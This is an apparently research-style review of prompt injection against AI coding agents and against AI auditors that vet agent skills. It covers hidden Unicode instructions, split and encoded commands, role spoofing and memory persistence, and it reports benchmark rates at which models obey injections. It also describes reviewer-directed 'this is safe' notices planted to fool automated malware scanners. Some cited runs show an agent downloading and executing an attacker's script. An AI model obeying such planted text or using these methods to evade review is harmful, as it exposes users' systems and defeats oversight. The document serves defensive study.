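Attackers encode instructions mainly to hide them. A model may understand an encoded or translated instruction that a simpler filter misses. Chang and colleagues describe a demonstration against Claude's computer-use feature in which the model refused a destructive command in plain text but carried it out when it was encoded. An encoded instruction influences an auditor's verdict only if the auditor decodes it, and the encoding may look suspicious because most skills have little need for unreadable text.

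An author can also split an instruction across several places so that each part looks less alarming. In an attack on the coding agent Devin, one web page contained an instruction to start a local file server, and a second contained an instruction to open that server to the internet. An auditor that judges each file separately could approve both parts. If the whole package fits in a single prompt, an auditor that reads it all at once is more likely to connect them.

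#### Invisible Unicode

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes "tag" characters that correspond to ordinary letters but aren't displayed. Text written in them is invisible to a person who opens the file, but the model still receives the characters as tokens and may read them as words. *Scary Agent Skills*, a February 2026 post on a security researcher's blog, Embrace The Red, demonstrates this. The researcher added an invisible instruction to a skill about security best practices from OpenAI's curated collection. When a user invoked the skill in Claude Code, the agent printed a phrase the researcher had chosen, then downloaded a script and ran it. The researcher had turned on automatic approval for shell commands, so Claude Code didn't ask for confirmation.

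This concealment works against people but is easy for software to detect. The researcher's scanner looks for runs of more than ten consecutive tag characters and decodes them into readable text. Some invisible characters are normal, for example in emoji, so their presence alone is weak evidence of hidden instructions. A scan of ClawHub and OpenAI's collection found emoji and a few test cases for security scanners, but no hidden instructions. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) also tests a scheme that uses zero-width characters, which a check for tag characters alone would miss.

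By 10 February 2026, when the researcher repeated the test, Claude Code consistently detected the invisible text and refused to follow it, though it wasn't clear whether Anthropic intended this as a lasting fix. The claude.ai website then had no such protection for skills. The researcher also had an agent propose a detection update to OpenClaw.

Invisible text in a skill file could target either the auditor or the user's agent, and it reaches the auditor if the surrounding software passes it on unchanged. Deleting the invisible characters before the model reads the file protects the auditor but also removes the evidence, and the user's agent still gets the original file. The software therefore needs to record what it found before deleting anything.

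### How the text works on the model

The simplest injection is an order, such as an instruction to return the verdict "safe". *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) distinguishes five other mechanisms. The text can imitate a trusted source, disguise its wording, give a reason to comply, describe a false situation, or dictate the form of the reply. All six can be used against an auditor. For example, the text might falsely claim that the files are only a test, which is hard to check from the files alone. Dictating the form of the reply suits an attack on an auditor because the auditor's software already expects a fixed format.

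Attackers usually combine these mechanisms. Damianakis and Psounis collected 444,498 distinct attack instructions from twenty public datasets and labelled 8,663 of them. Only 38.3% of the 4,663 labelled templates from benchmarks used a single mechanism. Disguise almost never appeared alone, presumably because a disguised text must still contain a request. Most individual attempts fail. In the two attack competitions in the collection, only about 2% of distinct submissions achieved their goal, but attackers can keep trying if an auditor allows unlimited submissions.

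Crowding out relies on a large volume of text rather than persuasion. Damianakis and Psounis class it as a form of disguise in which the attacker hides an instruction in noise. A skill's author could also hide the harmful step in pages of harmless documentation, or place it past the point where the auditor's software truncates the file.

#### Imitating another speaker

Role tags in a model's input show whether a message came from the operator, the user or a tool. Tool results, such as web pages and files, should carry the least authority. If models reliably tracked the tags, text from a web page could never pass for a user's message.

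Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) showed in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that, in practice, models rely heavily on style to identify the role of a piece of text. They wrapped the same web text in different role tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to identify the tag. Since the text was the same each time, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. When they then placed text written like a model's own reasoning inside user tags, the probe still classified it as the model's reasoning, with an average probability of 85%.

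This confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the least measured confusion to 70% in the group with the most. In a separate test with harmful requests, attacks that imitated a model's reasoning succeeded 61% of the time. When the researchers kept the argument but removed the imitated style, success fell to 10%, which is good evidence that the style causes much of the effect.

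In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested fake user messages inside tool results. The fakes imitated both users' writing style and the markers that separate messages. Agents refuse some requests whoever makes them, so the researchers compared how often an agent carried out a task when the request came from the real user and when it came from a fake message.

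| Model | Real user asks | Fake user asks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

For three of these five models, the fake user was about as effective as the real one. The test favored the attacker because the tool results included the injected text without escaping special characters. Under the benchmark's default format, which escapes them, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4 but not on Opus 5. It worked on both when the researchers switched to JSON.

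Edelman and colleagues did not test skills or other files of agent instructions. Their result applies most directly to an agent that opens SKILL.md with a file-reading tool, because the skill then arrives as a tool result. The equivalent attack on an auditor would be text that appears to end the skill and continue with the operator's instructions. This may well work, but their experiments don't measure it. Models use reserved tokens to mark the boundaries between messages. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) found that a forged message was more effective on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1 with the real tokens than with look-alike text. Auditing software that admits real boundary tokens from a skill's files therefore makes the forged message more effective.

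### When the text acts

Text aimed at an auditor generally has to work at once, because the auditor reads the skill, gives a verdict and moves on. Text aimed at the user's agent can be written to take effect only when the user makes a certain kind of request, for example to pay an invoice. A test that runs the skill in a sandbox may never meet that condition and so may miss the attack, but an auditor that reads the file can still see both the condition and the instruction.

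An injection can also make the agent save it to memory. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with a GPT-4 chat application that could save notes. After a reset, the application behaved normally until the user asked it to read its notes, which contained the injection. Chang and colleagues describe a later attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot through a document about Albert Einstein. Copilot summarised the document correctly and asked whether the summary had helped. Either answer caused Copilot to save a malicious instruction, which affected later conversations.

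Coding agents keep a similar store in ordinary files. *Bad Memory* (2026) describes how Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md at the start of a session and Codex does the same with AGENTS.md. If a skill gets the agent to add a line to one of these files, the line remains after the user uninstalls the skill. An auditor that starts afresh for each skill can't be affected this way. It can report an instruction to edit such a file as evidence against the skill, although some legitimate skills manage configuration files too.

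Existing tests cover these forms unevenly. Chang and colleagues classified nine prompt injection benchmarks and found that most attacks were visible, written in plain language, complete in one place and unconditional, and did not alter the agent's memory. A model's good score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how it handles the forms that are rarely tested.

### Skill-Inject

In *SKILL-INJECT*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents obey injections inside skills. They inserted instructions into 23 skills and gave agents ordinary tasks that used those skills, making 202 injection-task pairs. In 76 pairs the injection is obviously harmful, such as deleting the user's files or encrypting them and sending the password to the attacker. The other 126 use "contextual" injections, which may be legitimate depending on the organisation's rules. One example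 is an instruction to back up each edited document to an external server.

The researchers ran the contextual injections under three conditions. In the baseline condition, the agent had no extra guidance. In the legitimizing condition, an operator policy authorised the injected action, so the agent was right to carry it out. In the warning condition, an operator policy prohibited it. Each run took place in an isolated container, and a separate model checked the command history and files to see whether the agent had done the user's task and whether it had done the attacker's.

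The table gives the share of runs in which the agent carried out the injected instruction. This share differs from an auditor's attack success rate because no auditor was involved.

| Model | Contextual, baseline | Contextual, legitimizing | Contextual, warning | Obvious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.6% | 85.6% | 56.8% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 64.7% | 68.3% | 47.5% | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 59.7% | 53.2% | 25.9% | 42.7% |
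| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 57.6% | 74.8% | 45.3% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 68.3% | 42.4% | 42.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4% | 58.3% | 41.0% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.7% | 57.6% | 33.1% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.4% | 30.9% | 24.5% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.2% | 21.6% | 6.5% | 18.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 1.4% | 7.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.6% | 12.2% | 2.9% | 8.5% |

These numbers come from the paper's detailed results. The paper's text gives a higher baseline range, 41% to 79%, and the results cover 139 contextual pairs and 82 obvious cases, which doesn't match the 202 pairs in the benchmark. Small differences between models therefore mean little, though the large ones are harder to dismiss. All of these models also have newer successors. A prohibition lowered the rate for ten of the eleven models, but Gemini 3 Flash still carried out more than half of the prohibited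 actions. Haiku's rates are low partly because it did less overall, since it also completed the fewest user tasks in the baseline condition (64.8%).

With the operator's policy in place, Opus 4.5 carried out only 1.4% of the authorised actions, far fewer than with no policy. In one run it described the policy as part of a prompt injection attack. This is the reverse of role imitation, because the model mistook a real operator instruction for a fake one. The policy's wording may have contributed, since it had a heading in capitals and ended with an order to comply, as many injections do.

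The agent reads a skill's description before the user's task. Across three models, adding an injection to the description as well as the skill's body raised the average baseline rate from 46.8% to 64.5%. With the warning in place, the rate rose from 26.1% to 43.7%. Agents also carried out 71.8% of contextual injections delivered through scripts, compared with 53.8% of those written directly in SKILL.md, in many cases because they ran the script without checking it.

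An injection's position in the file also affected whether it worked. When the researchers tried each obvious injection at five different lines, Gemini 3 Pro carried out 63.9% of them at least once. Varying the user's task made no significant difference. A malicious author who can test a skill privately can therefore choose the most effective line before publishing.

#### The same models as auditors

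Schmotz and colleagues also asked seven models whether they would recommend using the skills. The prompt included the skill's scripts and required a yes or no. These rates count "no" as a flag.

| Auditor | Detection rate | False positive rate | Injected skills approved when the policy allowed the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.6% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 92.6% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
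| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.7% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.7% | 11.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 83.8% | 2.9% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.4% | 2.9% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 64.7% | 1.5% | 67.6% |

When auditing skills, models recognised many injections that they would have obeyed while working on a task. Sonnet 4.5 carried out 46.3% of the obvious injections during a user's task, but recommended only 10.3% of the injected skills when asked to judge them. The two tests may not cover exactly the same cases, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a model's response depends heavily on whether it is reading a skill for directions or for problems.

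The benchmark's injections target the user's agent, so the detection rates measure how well these models identify injected skills that contain nothing designed to influence an auditor. Even so, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini missed more than a third of the injected skills.

The last column shows how the auditors responded to permission from the operator. Opus and Sonnet rejected every injected skill even when the policy explicitly authorised the action, while four of the other models approved between 43% and 68% of them. The permission in this test was real, so the rejections were mistakes. An auditor that ignores all statements of permission may be harder to deceive, but its operator can't tell it which actions the organisation allows.

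## Text that tells the reviewer to approve

Reviewer-directed text in a skill or program tells the auditor how to judge it, unlike the injections in SKILL-INJECT. The text might claim that the code is safe, instruct the model to return a clean verdict, or say that the file needs no analysis. It has no effect when the program runs. The best evidence about it comes from JavaScript packages, web scripts and ordinary malware, not from skills.

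### An unused string in an npm package

In late 2025, Koi found an example in eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2, a package on the JavaScript registry npm that posed as a TypeScript extension of a popular plugin for the code checker ESLint. Version 1.2.1 defined a string containing an instruction to forget everything the reader knew and a claim that the code was legitimate and internally tested. Nothing else in the program used the string, so its only plausible audience was a model reading the source.

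The rest was routine credential theft. The package contained a copy of the real plugin's README but no ESLint rules. When a developer installed it, a script automatically collected the computer's environment variables, where developers often keep keys and passwords, and sent them to an outside address. Koi reported nearly 17,000 downloads, while The Hacker News, covering Koi's analysis, gave 18,988.

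The package stayed available for almost two years, and the string isn't needed to explain why. According to OSV's *MAL-2024-1019* (2024), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malware, an automated scanning project identified version 1.1.6 as malicious on 20 February 2024 because it contacted a domain associated with malicious activity. Npm left the package up, and the attacker kept publishing new versions. The record listed only version 1.1.6, so developers who installed a later version got no warning. The record gained an entry covering every version on 2 December 2025.

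Koi doesn't know whether the string ever fooled a security tool. The string's only documented effect is that Koi's scanner, which looks for attempts to manipulate AI tools, flagged the package. Koi sells that scanner, so it has a financial interest in the threat, but anyone can check the malware record.

### Other cases in circulation

In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) traces text aimed at AI analysts through 84 malware samples that Cisco's research group Talos collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest is a short remote-access script with a comment telling AI tools that they don't need to analyse it. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine unrelated scripts from at least four actors.

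The copying shows that attackers think the comment is worth including, but adding two lines of text takes little effort, so this is weak evidence that the comment works. In Talos's tests, the best techniques moved the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs.

Text directed at the reviewer works only if the auditor reads it, so it is a different tactic from the hidden instructions that VirusTotal reported in October 2026 in its series on 35,878 submitted skills. A skill can combine the two by hiding a harmful step and including a visible reassurance.

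### Cloudflare's experiment

Cloudflare lets customers run small programs, called Workers, on its network and uses automated tools to check them for abuse. In March 2026, its threat researchers were tracking a surge in scripts for VPN and proxy tunnelling when they found one with thousands of lines of repeated notices to AI code reviewers. The notices, in several languages, described the file as a legitimate private project containing ordinary, safe code.

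A first test of 2,700 model calls on short snippets suggested that the tactic mostly backfires, because heavy safety claims made most of the cheaper models more likely to treat the code as suspicious. But an auditor normally sees a whole script, and attackers sometimes scatter these claims through the code.

Cloudflare (2026) therefore ran a larger test on 100 whole scripts that its production rules had blocked: 52 for phishing, 35 for proxying or tunnelling, 7 for file hosting and 6 for streaming abuse. The researchers inserted between 1 and 1,000 notices at random points between statements, with 23 variants per script. They then asked seven unnamed models, three frontier models and four faster, cheaper ones, whether each version was malicious or benign.

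The table gives each model's detection rate by number and language of notices. The last row is a simple average of the seven models.

| Model | No notices | 20, English | 1,000, English | 1,000, Estonian | 1,000, Chinese | 1,000, Russian | 1,000, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% | 83% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% | 65% | 69% | 69% | 67% |
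| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% | 72% | 79% | 75% | 79% |
| Non-frontier 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% | 69% | 74% | 78% | 68% |
| Non-frontier 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% | 85% | 89% | 86% | 84% |
| Non-frontier 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% | 73% | 69% | 82% | 79% |
| Non-frontier 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% | 66% | 71% | 75% | 68% |
| Average | 68% | 67% | 75% | 73% | 76% | 78% | 75% |

Twenty notices changed the average share of scripts flagged by less than a point, because some models flagged fewer scripts and others flagged more. Non-frontier model 1's rate fell by 23 points, which implies an attack success rate of at least 26% (23 of the 90 scripts it had flagged). Non-frontier model 3's rate fell by 5 points, frontier model 1's didn't change, and the other four models' rates rose. With 1,000 English notices, five of the seven models flagged more scripts than with none, and non-frontier model 2's rate rose from 65% to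 91%.

The language of the notices affected some models' results. Non-frontier model 3 flagged scripts with Russian notices 14 percentage points more often than those with English ones, and described the Russian comments as signs of social engineering. Cloudflare also reports that frontier models 2 and 3 had a marked bias against Chinese and Arabic, but its figures show a difference of only 4 points for frontier model 3 and one point, up or down, for frontier model 2, where one point is one script out of 100. Estonian worked best for the attacker on average, but scripts with Estonian notices were still flagged slightly more often than scripts with no notices.

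All 100 scripts were malicious or abusive, so the study could not measure a false positive rate. Some of the misses may be disagreements about policy, because a proxy script can break Cloudflare's rules without being malicious.

### Comment share and file size

Cloudflare's researchers concluded that the number of notices matters less than the share of the file they take up. They call a share below 1% the "bypass zone".

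| Share of the file taken up by notices | Valid answers | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 789 | 67.3% |
| Below 1% | 2,528 | 53.3% |
| 1% to 10% | 822 | 77.0% |
| 25% to 50% | 283 | 97.9% |
| Above 50% | 439 | 98.9% |

The row below 1% probably has more than its share of large files, because a 50 KB script passes 1% with about 500 bytes of notices, while a 4 MB script needs about 40 KB. The models missed most of the large files anyway, so the difference between the rows may not mean that a few discreet notices fool the models while a large number expose the author.

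Cloudflare also published detection rates by file size, which allow a fairer comparison.

| File size | Scripts | No notices | 1 notice | 20 notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100 KB to 500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB to 1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1 MB to 3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

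No size group shows a drop close to the 14 points in the comment-share figures. For scripts under 100 KB, one notice made almost no difference and 20 notices raised detection by about 5 points. The largest drop, about 7 points, is in a group of three scripts, where the percentages match 17 flags in 24 answers without notices and 14 in 22 with them. The only drop based on a reasonable number of cases is about 5 points, for scripts over 3 MB.

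The mix of files could account for the rest. Without notices, the models flagged 17.6% of the scripts over 3 MB and about 91% of all the others. Let x be the share of answers that concern the biggest scripts. If notices have no effect whatever, the overall detection rate is

0.176x + 0.91(1 − x)

This comes to 53.3% when x is about 0.51. The biggest scripts make up 33% of the collection, so they would have to account for about half of the answers in the row below 1%. Cloudflare doesn't publish the mix of script sizes in that row, but a shift from 33% to about half is plausible given how quickly small scripts leave it.

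The top of the scale has the same problem. Small scripts reach a 25% share far more easily than big ones, and the models flagged about 96% of the scripts under 500 KB when they contained no notices, so detection rates of 98% and 99% are a gain of two or three points. Comparing 0 and 1,000 notices across the whole collection gives better evidence that repetition raises detection, because it uses the same 100 scripts each time. In that comparison, detection rose by about 7 points on average.

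So the study doesn't establish that lures work best when they make up less than 1% of a file. It does show that file size matters a great deal, though the reason is less clear. The researchers argue that harmless library code dilutes the model's attention, even when everything fits in the context window. But the largest window in the study held 2.8 MB, so no model read any of the 33 biggest scripts in full. In many of those cases, the model may not have received the harmful lines at all.

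Size probably also explains the odd result for non-frontier model 1. To flag 90 of the 100 scripts, it must have flagged at least 23 of the 33 biggest, although its window held only 376 KB, or about an eighth of a 3 MB file. With 20 notices it missed 33 scripts. Very few of those can have been under 500 KB, because all the models together made only about three mistakes on scripts that small. The notices therefore worked most clearly when the model saw only a fragment of the script and had little evidence to weigh against the reassurance.

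The total of 18,400 calls is also odd, because 100 scripts, 23 variants and seven models make only 16,100. Eight models would make 18,400, and the combined figures fit eight answers per script, so they may include a model missing from the per-model results. This doesn't affect the argument about size, which relies only on the combined figures.

A typical SKILL.md is a few kilobytes long, so the results for scripts under 100 KB are the most relevant. A skill that bundles a large code library is closer to the bottom row.

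### Answers that contain no verdict

At 1,000 notices, frontier models 1 and 3 sometimes returned garbled text or refused to answer. Cloudflare doesn't report how often this happened. It left malformed answers out of the comment-share figures, so those figures cover only usable verdicts. A registry can't leave such cases out, because its software has to do something with every skill.

Suppose an auditor examines 100 malicious skills, flags 76, approves 14 and gives no usable answer on 10. If the software blocks a skill only when it receives the word "malicious", 24 of them get through. If it publishes a skill only when it receives a well-formed "benign", the same answers let 14 through. Under the first rule, an attacker can get a skill through by making the auditor's answer unusable, without persuading it that the skill is safe.

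Some attackers already try to make AI scanners refuse to continue. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine, with a comment meant to trigger such a refusal. ESET doesn't report that the comment worked against the target's defences. But a refusal is a normal output for these models, and a developer who has planned only for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts may overlook it.

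The remedy is to give skills without a valid verdict their own status, as OpenClaw does, and to keep them unpublished until a retry succeeds or a person reviews them. At the 6.1% error rate on the SkillVetBench leaderboard, a registry that receives 500 new skills a day would hold back about 30, most of them harmless. An attacker could also add to the queue on purpose. Retries help little when text in the skill causes the failure. The software should record which kind of failure occurred, since a model's refusal to review a skill for formatting spreadsheets is a good reason to inspect the file.

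### Research on models as judges

An auditor is a special case of "LLM-as-a-judge", in which a language model grades answers, essays or code. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) screened 863 works on the security of such judges and reviewed 45.

Several older attacks use automated search to find effective text. Raina and colleagues (2024) found that phrases of a few words, developed on a small model, also inflated the scores given by larger ones. JudgeDeceiver, by Shi and colleagues (2024), made four open models choose the attacker's answer 89% to 99% of the time. Zhao and colleagues (2025) showed that almost empty answers could be wrongly marked correct in as many as 80% to 90% of cases.

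Attackers don't always need a search. Maloyan and Namiot, whose work Al Masoud and colleagues also review, found that a plain instruction to the judge worked better than a more elaborate one on every model tested. The average success rate across their attacks was 50% to 68% against open models and 27% to 44% against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both now several generations old.

These rates are far higher than most of Cloudflare's, but the tasks differ. A judge of essays assesses fluency and completeness, which are partly matters of taste, and has no harmful code to compare with the author's claims. However, an auditor normally judges each skill alone, and Raina and colleagues found that judges are easier to manipulate when they score one text by itself than when they compare two.

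An attack's reported success rate also depends on how success is defined. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a test framework called RobustJudge and ran 15 attacks across 13 models. They counted an attack as successful if it raised the judge's score for a deliberately poor answer by any amount, after subtracting any real change in quality. By that standard, the strongest attack succeeded 94.6% of the time on translation tasks. When the judge had to choose between the poor answer and a good one, it failed to pick the good one 51.1% of the time.

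Across seven attacks, GPT-5's scores rose in 82.8% of cases, but the average rise was only a little over one point on a ten-point scale. If an auditor rejects every skill that scores below 5, a one-point rise changes the verdict only for rejected skills that already scored at least 4. Success rates that count any score increase therefore can't stand in for an auditor's attack success rate, which counts only changed verdicts. The results do suggest that persuasive text is most dangerous in borderline cases.

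Li, Xu and colleagues also found that the wording of the judge's own prompt greatly affected how often attacks succeeded. One attack on the small open model Mistral-7B succeeded 37.5% of the time with one standard prompt and 96.3% with another, so testing a model under one prompt gives only weak evidence about an auditor that uses a different one. Models designed for reasoning had no consistent advantage.

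Judges also failed more often on some tasks than on others. In the two-answer comparison, the failure rate across three attacks and four judges averaged 74.0% on code summaries, compared with 28% to 31% on logic, mathematics and factual recall. Of these tasks, assessing code summaries is the closest to an auditor's work, since an auditor also has to decide whether a skill's description matches its contents.

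### When the text gives its author away

Fetterman argues that text aimed at AI analysts is always detectable, because it has to be in plain text for the model to read it. The argument is strong for ordinary malware, since a compiled program or a remote-access script rarely has a reason to address an AI. But nearly every line of a skill addresses an AI, so the suspicious feature has to be something narrower, a sentence that tells the skill's reviewer what to conclude.

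Security skills that quote sentences telling the reviewer to approve can cause false alarms. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) ran SkillSpector, without its language model, on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files that their firm uses or might install. They read all 276 High and Critical findings. None pointed to anything malicious, and 269 were false alarms, some caused by quoted injection phrases.

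Suppose, for illustration, that a registry has 10,000 skills, 30 of them malicious, and that reviewer-directed text, or something that looks like it, appears in 6 of the malicious skills and 20 of the harmless ones. Finding such text in a skill would raise the chance that it is malicious from 0.3% to 23% (6 in 26). That is easily enough to justify sending the skill to a human reviewer, but too little for an automatic ban. Nobody has published the real proportions for skills, and they would change if attackers saw that registries were checking.

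A registry can make the signal stronger by giving authors a place to explain themselves, such as the publisher's context that ClawScan reads. Honest authors can justify an unusual permission there, so they have less reason to address the auditor from inside a script.

Whether the text helps the attacker depends on the auditor. It is most likely to work when the model sees only part of the package, when the case is borderline, or when the software treats a broken answer as approval. It is a poor choice when the harmful step is short, plain and fully visible, as in Cloudflare's small scripts. The models already flagged 94% of those, and flagged even more after 20 notices. Adding the text is an even worse choice against a scanner like Koi's, which treats it as a finding.

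An adaptive attacker has better odds because they can keep revising the wording until the auditor approves. Cloudflare's notices were fixed in advance, so its figures don't measure this advantage. The attacker can also replace the direct appeal with claims that look like ordinary documentation, which leaves the auditor no obvious sign of manipulation to report.

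## False claims in comments and descriptions

A comment or description can mislead an auditor without giving it orders or mentioning reviewers. A comment might state that another service has already checked the input, or the documentation might describe an upload as a backup. Honest authors write such sentences all the time, often truthfully, so an auditor can't treat them as signs of an attack, but it can't discard them either.

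### Why the auditor needs the author's explanation

An action such as reading a server's access keys can be normal in one skill and alarming in another. Koc and colleagues point out that whether it is alarming can also depend on who wrote the skill, what the author disclosed and how much authority the user gives the agent.

Scanners that don't take a skill's purpose into account raise many false alarms. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, ran six skill detectors on 1,477 labelled skills and read the findings behind the false alarms. Clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for the user, was wrongly blocked for sending an API key (a password that a program uses to log in to an online service) to the service that had issued the key. Of the 2,790 findings they analysed, 36% concerned access to credentials or local files and settings, and 47%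 of those involved normal dealings with a service. *SkillSentry* (2026) reports that scanners based on language models flagged 43% to 54% of the harmless skills in another set.

Better instructions can make an auditor more accurate. Yang and colleagues revised the prompt of skill-vetter, a skill that guides a coding agent through an audit, to address the errors they had found. With GPT-5.4 as the model, false alarms on 150 harmless skills fell from about 66 to 9, and misses on 150 malicious ones fell from about 11 to 6. However, the auditor still relies on what a skill's author says the skill is for, and the researchers did not write skills to exploit this.

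One possible safeguard is to flag any skill whose code does more than its description says. In *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 4,556 skills that contain code and found that 9.4% did something relevant to security that the description didn't cover. According to the description in their example, the skill only reads and analyses files, but its code also sends an API key to an outside address. Another 24.3% of the skills stayed within the scope of a vaguer description.

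The study didn't judge intent, but most of these authors were probably careless rather than malicious. If 30 of 10,000 skills are malicious and 940 have a mismatch, at most about 3% of the mismatched skills are malicious. The rule also misses an author who discloses the harmful step but gives a false reason for it.

The attackers behind ClawHavoc described malware as a required helper program. Yang and colleagues found the same kind of claim in a skill for summarising YouTube videos. Cisco's scanner, using DeepSeek-V4, processed the harmful instruction but, because of the false explanation, classified the installation as a normal setup step and reported no threat.

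Failures of judgement like this accounted for between 64% and 90% of the misses among detectors that used a language model. In these cases, the detector identified the harmful content but still didn't block the skill. The author's explanation wasn't always the reason. Some detectors rated the finding too low, and others dismissed malicious instructions because the package contained no code that carried them out.

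### Claims that the files can't settle

An auditor can test some claims by reading the code, such as a comment saying that a function rejects file paths outside the project folder. Other claims are about things outside the package, such as a statement that a company's gateway filters every request first or that a security team approved the code. Even a more capable model can't verify these claims from the files.

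An auditor that believes the claims in a skill's comments and description lets the skill's author decide the verdict, but one that assumes they are all false flags many skills whose claims are true. A better approach is to report what the skill does and what must be true for that to be safe. For example, the auditor could say that a skill uploads every document to a certain address, and that this is acceptable only if the address belongs to the user's company. The user may know immediately whether it does. A registry often can't determine this, since the answer may differ from one user to the next, so a status such as ClawHub's "review" is more accurate than "pass".

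### A test with fixed comments

The most direct experiment on false comments, reported in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026), used vulnerable code, not malicious skills. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, usually the result of an honest mistake. Thornton wrote 100 short programs (50 in Python, 30 in JavaScript and 20 in Java), each with one vulnerability, and changed the comments while keeping the executable code the same.

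Every program had five versions: one with no comments, and one each with accurate comments, neutral comments, comments that misdescribed the code, and "adversarial" comments. The adversarial comments claimed, for example, that a security team had approved the code or that another system handled the danger. For the first 30 programs, Thornton also tried three more elaborate kinds of comments: invented review records, long accurate comments that drew attention away from the flaw, and false safety arguments that cited real standards.

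Eight models produced 9,366 evaluations across the comments and prompts. The main comparison tested programs without comments against the same programs with adversarial comments, under a standard security prompt.

| Model | Detection rate, no comments | Detection rate, adversarial comments | Newly missed | Newly found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
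| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

The share of vulnerabilities missed changed by between −5 and +4 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. (Sonar Pro's comparison covers only 75 programs.)

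The last two columns show why the attack success rate can mislead by itself. DeepSeek-Coder missed 12 of the 53 vulnerabilities it had found without comments, an attack success rate of 23%, but it also found 17 it had missed before. Models vary from run to run, and Thornton ran each combination only once, so nobody can tell how many of the 12 misses the comments caused. An attack success rate needs a second run of the unchanged sample as a control.

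A non-significant result does not rule out a real effect. By a rough calculation from the table, Llama's result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 8. Claude's range is only a few points wide.

Elaborate comments made almost no difference to detection when Thornton compared the same programs with and without them. Detection was higher with elaborate comments than for the full set of programs because those comments were tested on the first 30 programs, which were easier. Without comments, detection was 98.0% on those 30 and 90.5% on the other 70.

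Some flaws were hard to detect regardless of the comments. Four of the five commercial models missed a flaw that leaked secret data through the program's running time, even when the code had no comments.

#### Limits of the test

One person wrote all the programs, and most are only 15 to 60 lines long. All of them are vulnerable, so the study couldn't measure false positives, and a model that flagged everything would look unaffected by the comments. The comments were also fixed in advance.

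The scoring is also a weakness, because an answer counted as a detection if it contained a keyword associated with the vulnerability. A model could approve a program, repeat the comment's assurance that there is no risk of SQL injection (input that runs as a database command), and still be credited with finding the flaw. Thornton argues that this bias cancels out because the same keywords apply to every version, but some bias remains because a model can repeat a comment only in the versions that have one. An audit of 14 answers to the elaborate comments found one such case. Fourteen answers are too few to estimate the error well, and the measured effects are only a few points.

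Even so, only a large scoring error could hide a sharp drop in detection. The study is good evidence that fixed false comments rarely stop strong models from detecting a familiar flaw in a short program.

### Four defences against false comments

Thornton then tested four defences in 4,646 further evaluations. One removed the comments. Another ran the model twice, with and without comments, and kept every vulnerability found in either run. The third added static analysis findings to the prompt for the model to verify. The last used about 30 rules to find suspicious comments and warned the model about any matches.

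| Defence | All models | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek Chat | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, adversarial comments | 92.5% | 94.0% | 91.9% | 93.0% | 92.0% |
| Comments removed | 93.2% | 96.9% | 95.9% | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| Two runs | 96.1% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| Static-analysis findings supplied | 96.9% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Warning about suspicious comments | 95.1% | 96.9% | 96.9% | 92.8% | 93.8% |

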